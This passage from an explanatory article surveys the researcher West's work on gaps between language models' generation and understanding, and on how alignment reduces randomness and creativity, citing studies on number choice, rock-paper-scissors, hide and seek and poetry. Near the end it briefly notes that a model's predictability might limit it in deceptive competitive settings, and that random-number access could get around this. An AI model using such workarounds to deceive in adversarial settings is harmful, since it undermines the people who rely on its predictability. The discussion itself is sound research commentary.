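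They also suggest that a language model imitates a medium, the writing of many authors, more than any one person. It may therefore get the style and general shape of a document right while neglecting details that a single author would keep consistent. Models are also trained on far more text than anyone could read. By one estimate they cite, an average reader would need over 32 years to read Wikipedia alone. The training data may often already contain a solution that a person would have to work out.

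The last conjecture is that companies and researchers may have favoured designs that are good at producing expert-level writing and drawing, because these are hard for people and therefore economically valuable. "The Generative AI Paradox" mentions three remedies: different training objectives, limits on memorisation and stronger incentives for researchers to work on understanding.

### Two related papers from 2023

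West co-authored two other papers from that year on similar failures. *Faith and Fate*, led by Dziri, tested models on problems with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles. Accuracy collapsed as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were matching fragments of working from their training data without having learned a general method, and that small errors compounded from step to step. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the pattern persisted for some time. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that the leading models of that year failed at tasks people find easy but tedious when the tasks were long enough.

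The other paper, led by Alisa Liu, introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences. In "the old men and women left", for example, the women may or may not be old. When GPT-4 tried to spell out the different meanings, crowdworkers judged 32% of its attempts correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. This result complicates the paradox, because spelling out a meaning is itself writing, and GPT-4 did it much worse than people. When a writing task depends on seeing a fine distinction, a model can fail at both generation and understanding.

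### Follow-ups and newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the original language tests on newer models, so it is unclear whether the 10-out-of-13 result still holds. Later researchers have mostly tested related ideas, usually without measuring how well people perform.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, asked whether a model that can answer a question can also mark other models' answers to it. On 905 trivia questions, GPT-4 answered 88% correctly but marked only 80% of answers correctly on average. Most of that gap comes from one weak model, Vicuna-13b, whose answers often contained new questions it had made up. GPT-4 marked 64% of Vicuna's answers correctly and 87% to 88% of those from two stronger models. Google's PaLM-2 was better at marking (70%) than at answering (66%). More tellingly, GPT-4 failed to accept about 8% of its own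 correct answers, a failure that resembles the mistakes West and colleagues found in their interrogative tests.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is more closely related. It argues that a few exam questions can test a student because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who defines a haiku correctly, for example, can almost certainly recognise one. If models misunderstand in other ways, the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding. The researchers call the resulting illusion of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

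Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they misjudged just over a quarter of the examples they were given and failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit one. This gap is between explaining a concept and using it, so the results only partly match the 2023 hypothesis. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme and then recognised that they did not, so it failed at generation rather than judgement. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but they did not test any people.

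In a test very close to interrogative evaluation, they also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.03. Evidently, language models don't inevitably contradict themselves in this way. But o3-mini was not consistent in general. It scored 0.66 on a similar scale when it had to invent related questions, answer them and grade the answers.

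Other researchers describe a gap in the opposite direction. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for cases where models check answers better than they produce them, and *UQ* (2025) reports that on hard questions, models' ability to check answers grows faster than their ability to produce them as models improve. Many problems in mathematics and computing also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to confirm. These findings don't refute West and colleagues, because people also find checking easier, and the hypothesis is about how much better people are than models at checking. But the findings are a reason not to assume that models are generally worse at judging answers than at producing them.

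The same model can now often both interpret and generate images, which removes one weakness of the 2023 tests. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model could answer either in words or with a picture. Most models did better in words. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 answered 96% of the questions about world knowledge correctly in words and 68% with pictures. Several models did better with pictures when they had to follow instructions for editing an image. The study has no human scores, so it doesn't test the hypothesis either, but the typical failure is now to answer correctly in words and fail to draw the answer.

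The everyday mistakes that prompted the 2023 paper have become rarer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The questions were developed from ones that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general.

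Kelly and colleagues' results are relevant to the puzzle behind the hypothesis, but they don't test the hypothesis itself, because the study didn't compare generation with understanding and left out image generation. Models that contribute to formally verified mathematics still fail on simple questions, but now only occasionally, and 73% of the failures involve visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped much less with those failures than with errors on text.

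## What alignment training takes away, and West's public views

West is interested in language models' failures on simple questions partly because they offer clues to how models differ from people. He says engineers ask how to make models do what we want, but he would rather ask, "what do models want to do in the first place?" "Want" here is a figure of speech for what a model tends to produce before anyone steers it. One way to study this is to compare base models with aligned ones.

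### Cataloguing behaviour

This outlook goes back at least to an essay from his doctoral years, *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*. In it, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) imagined that a company releases the "Newformer", a model that beats every transformer (the design behind most current language models) on nearly all tests. Its internal design is completely different, nobody can afford to train another one, and smaller versions don't behave the same way. The three researchers asked how such a model should be studied.

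Test scores would show only that the Newformer is better, and many tools for looking inside transformers would no longer apply. A catalogue of behaviours would still be useful. Researchers could ask whether the Newformer repeats itself as older models do, or how many examples it needs to learn a new task. Holtzman and his co-authors therefore wanted researchers to establish what models do before asking how or why they do it.

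Their running example is copying. Researchers first noticed that transformers could correctly reuse unfamiliar names from their input. Others then knew what to look for inside the network, and found components that do the copying and, later, related ones that continue more abstract patterns. A score for summarising would not have shown whether a model copies. Someone also had to read GPT-2's output to discover that it writes a summary if "TL;DR" follows an article, because a benchmark would not have revealed this.

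The essay defines a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, such as whether the text will get stuck in a loop. A good rule is short and removes a lot of uncertainty, so the aim is to minimise

length of the rule + α × uncertainty about the output that remains once the rule is known

where α sets the weight of the second part. *BottleSum* made a similar trade between brevity and predictive value.

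A "complex system" here is one whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from its parts, as waves are hard to predict from a single water molecule. Holtzman and colleagues argued that language models are much easier to study than brains because researchers can repeat an experiment exactly or alter a copy without harming the original. But these advantages depend on open models, since a company can change a model behind a paid interface without telling anyone.

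The essay proposes a research programme but does not supply the catalogue. It also assumes that most behaviours worth naming will persist when model designs change. This is plausible for copying but less so for failures, since the everyday mistakes behind the Generative AI Paradox became rarer within three years.

### Predicting and acting

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a model to act towards goals makes it worse at predicting text in general. West was the fourth of five authors and Holtzman the last. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model is then rewarded for the kind they prefer.

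Their main experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. They compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, research papers, recent news and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF versions were consistently worse. This is hardly surprising on web pages, because RLHF optimises something other than predicting the next word, but they were also worse on the assistant conversations, which resemble what they learned to produce.

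Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the RLHF versions still performed worse. This suggests the loss is more than superficial, although the researchers claimed only that the ability is not trivial to recover.

RLHF models were very good at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most likely next word or word fragment an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of about ten words appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. Such "anchor spans" tended to appear in the same order, with more varied text between them.

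The proposed explanation is that long answers need some kind of plan. One odd word can throw off the rest of a base model's answer, whereas a model that keeps returning to familiar phrases can predict what will follow. Li and colleagues inferred that the trade-off may be fundamental, because a model has to reduce uncertainty about its own future text to act well but preserve uncertainty about what comes next to predict other people's text.

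They argued for this claim but did not prove it, and they limited it to models of fixed capacity. A large enough model might learn both to predict and to act, and switch between them on request. The researchers also suggested a system that uses a predicting model or an acting model as needed. Their experiments covered two families of base models and one approach to alignment.

### Random numbers, games and poems

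West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, looked for tasks where predictability is a drawback. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 base model in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), and four aligned versions of each. Meta made one of these versions, Llama-Instruct. The other three follow Tulu, an openly published recipe. Tulu-SFT is trained on example answers, Tulu-DPO is trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Tulu-Full combines both methods with reinforcement learning.

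The simplest task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, as people often do, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. On a standard measure, the aligned models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers. Raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, did not make the 8B aligned models' answers as even as the base model's. Much of the extra randomness produced invalid answers.

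The result was less clear when the models wrote ten numbers in a row. At 70B, all three Tulu models came closer to an even spread than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and all ten differ only about once in 650 tries. Yet sequences without repeats were the most common kind for every aligned model, while the base models usually had three repeats.

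This matters in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. The safe approach is to choose moves at random with set probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and the opponent always plays paper. Over 100 rounds, the player on average loses 50 with rock, ties 25 with paper and wins 25 with scissors, for a net score of −25. A player who chooses each move a third of the time scores 0 on average, whatever the opponent does.

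West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. They also tested hide and seek, in which the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores below are percentages of rounds won minus percentages lost:

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
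|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model ranked first in every column, though it was far from random. In hide and seek, the program found the 70B base model in 24.5% of rounds and Llama-Instruct in 69.0%. It would find a perfectly random hider in about 14%. Aligned models also became more predictable after winning or tying a round of rock-paper-scissors than after losing one.

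These scores measure how far an ideal opponent could exploit a model, not how often the model would lose to a person, who ordinarily can't see its probabilities. A person could still notice some of the model's habits by watching. The program was not quite an ideal opponent, because it maximised its chance of winning the next round and ignored the difference between a tie and a loss.

For the poetry test, West and Potts used the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). Paid judges made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant on none. Judges' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all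 with originality (−0.08). Since alignment often relies on raters' preferences, this may be why it favours pleasant verse.

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests about once in 81 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the study is small, with only 60 comparisons among 15 poems in each contest, or about eight per poem. "Original" may also mean little more than different from the other entries. All five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems open with one of two lines ("Rich aroma fills the air" is one), and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". The base model's winning poem about sleep uses "thy" and could pass for a pastiche of old verse. It stood out among these entries, but a reader of poetry might not call it original.

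### Inherent or fixable?

The number result has also held up in models other than Llama. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every possible answer directly, which avoided the noise of sampling. In all 15 pairs of small open models, from several developers, the aligned version spread its probability less evenly than its base. The most extreme was a version of Google's Gemma 3 that put practically all its probability on 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30. Seven was the most likely answer between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33 tests of aligned models, but over larger ranges no single number was the most likely answer across models.

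The evidence on creative work is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how varied the answers should be. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, produced two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 models, shared by Jiang's team, and found rivers in 90.2%, weaving in only 3.3%, and various rarer images.

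The sameness is real in this example, but the example was favourable, since the topic of time drew less varied answers than most of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. West and Potts's number and game tests avoid this problem because the correct distribution is known, but their poetry test does not.

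Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, traced part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. If training rewards typical text, the aligned model's probabilities take the form

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the raters' bias and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its base. Take three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With an invented γ of 3, they become 78%, 17% and 5%.

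Sharpening the base model's preferences could explain how 7 grew from a mild favourite into a dominant one, but not why aligned models avoid multiples of 10. Ansari found that aligned models almost never choose these numbers, while base models choose them about as often as chance predicts, so the base models had no aversion to sharpen.

The proposed remedy is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and *Verbalized Sampling* reports that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be the important part, since in tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities.

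The choice of training method also greatly affects how much diversity a model keeps. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three ways of training the same 7B base model, Olmo 3. Two began with example answers and ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity of meaning. The third went straight to reinforcement learning and kept 93%. The largest single drop, 62%, came from training on worked solutions by just two other models.

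But the third route kept its variety without improving the writing much. On creative prompts, an automated judge preferred stories from the first two routes to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred those from the third only about half the time. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that prompting and other fixes after training cannot solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since their method did not recover a third of the base model's diversity.

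*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives the clearest reason to think that training on examples need not narrow a model. The researchers trained four small aligned models on people's answers to large social surveys. Before this training, in three of the models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. But these models were trained to match a known population, and a general assistant has no such target. Skobelev and colleagues also noted that the narrowing caused by learning from preferences does not disappear with more preference data.

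The problem is easy to avoid for random choices. West and Potts pointed out that an ordinary program can supply random numbers. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), stronger models followed random numbers from the system when the prompt hinted that they should. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes another method, in which the model writes a random string and calculates its choice from the characters.

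The loss seems to come from common training recipes, and developers could avoid or reverse much of it. But nobody has yet shown how to keep all of a base model's variety in an assistant that people like equally well, so Li and colleagues' deeper trade-off remains possible.

### Trust, evaluation and safety

West's public statements mostly concern reliability. He told UBC Computer Science that if models work 90% of the time and make odd mistakes in the other 10%, "people will probably end up trusting those mistakes". He worried about uses such as financial or life advice, where people may never have checked that the answers are right. The percentages are illustrative, and he cited no study.

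West wants to help people develop a better sense of where models fail, which is why he wants tests to seek out edge cases. In the abstract of a seminar at Cambridge, *Mapping the (Jagged) Landscape of LLM Capabilities*, West (2025) called this intuition a missing piece for broad adoption. He noted that a model that writes a well-reasoned essay on 14th-century theology may not answer questions on the subject accurately. He was especially interested in failures that force researchers to form new hypotheses about how models work.

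In *Can Helpful Assistants be Unpredictable?*, for a talk at the University of Chicago, West (2025) wrote that alignment improves performance on a broad range of tasks, particularly those with a clear correct answer, but somewhat reduces unpredictability and creativity. He has also criticised the reliance on scale, and in 2024 described the energy and monetary costs of the largest models as "staggering".

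West and Potts suggested that the loss of unpredictability may even make models safer. Mixed strategies are useful mainly in competitive settings, some of which involve deception, so a model that is bad at them may be less dangerous there. But they also noted that an agent bargaining for its user needs to be hard to predict. The safety gain is probably fragile, because a model with access to a random number generator can get around the weakness.

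Their ethics statement says they support deploying only safe systems to the general public, and that their results are no reason to make large, untested base models widely available. This is in some tension with the 2023 essay, which called open models a prerequisite for the science it proposed. Limited access for researchers could satisfy both aims, but neither paper says how limited that access should be.

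West has also worked on whose values a model should reflect. He co-wrote *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), a 13-author paper led by Taylor Sorensen on AI and the plurality of human values, rights and duties. Training can also reduce the diversity of a model's answers about values. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, the route trained on solutions from two models lost 78% of its diversity on questions meant to draw out differing values.

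West has made no known public statements about catastrophic risk from AI or about AI regulation, so his views on both are unknown.
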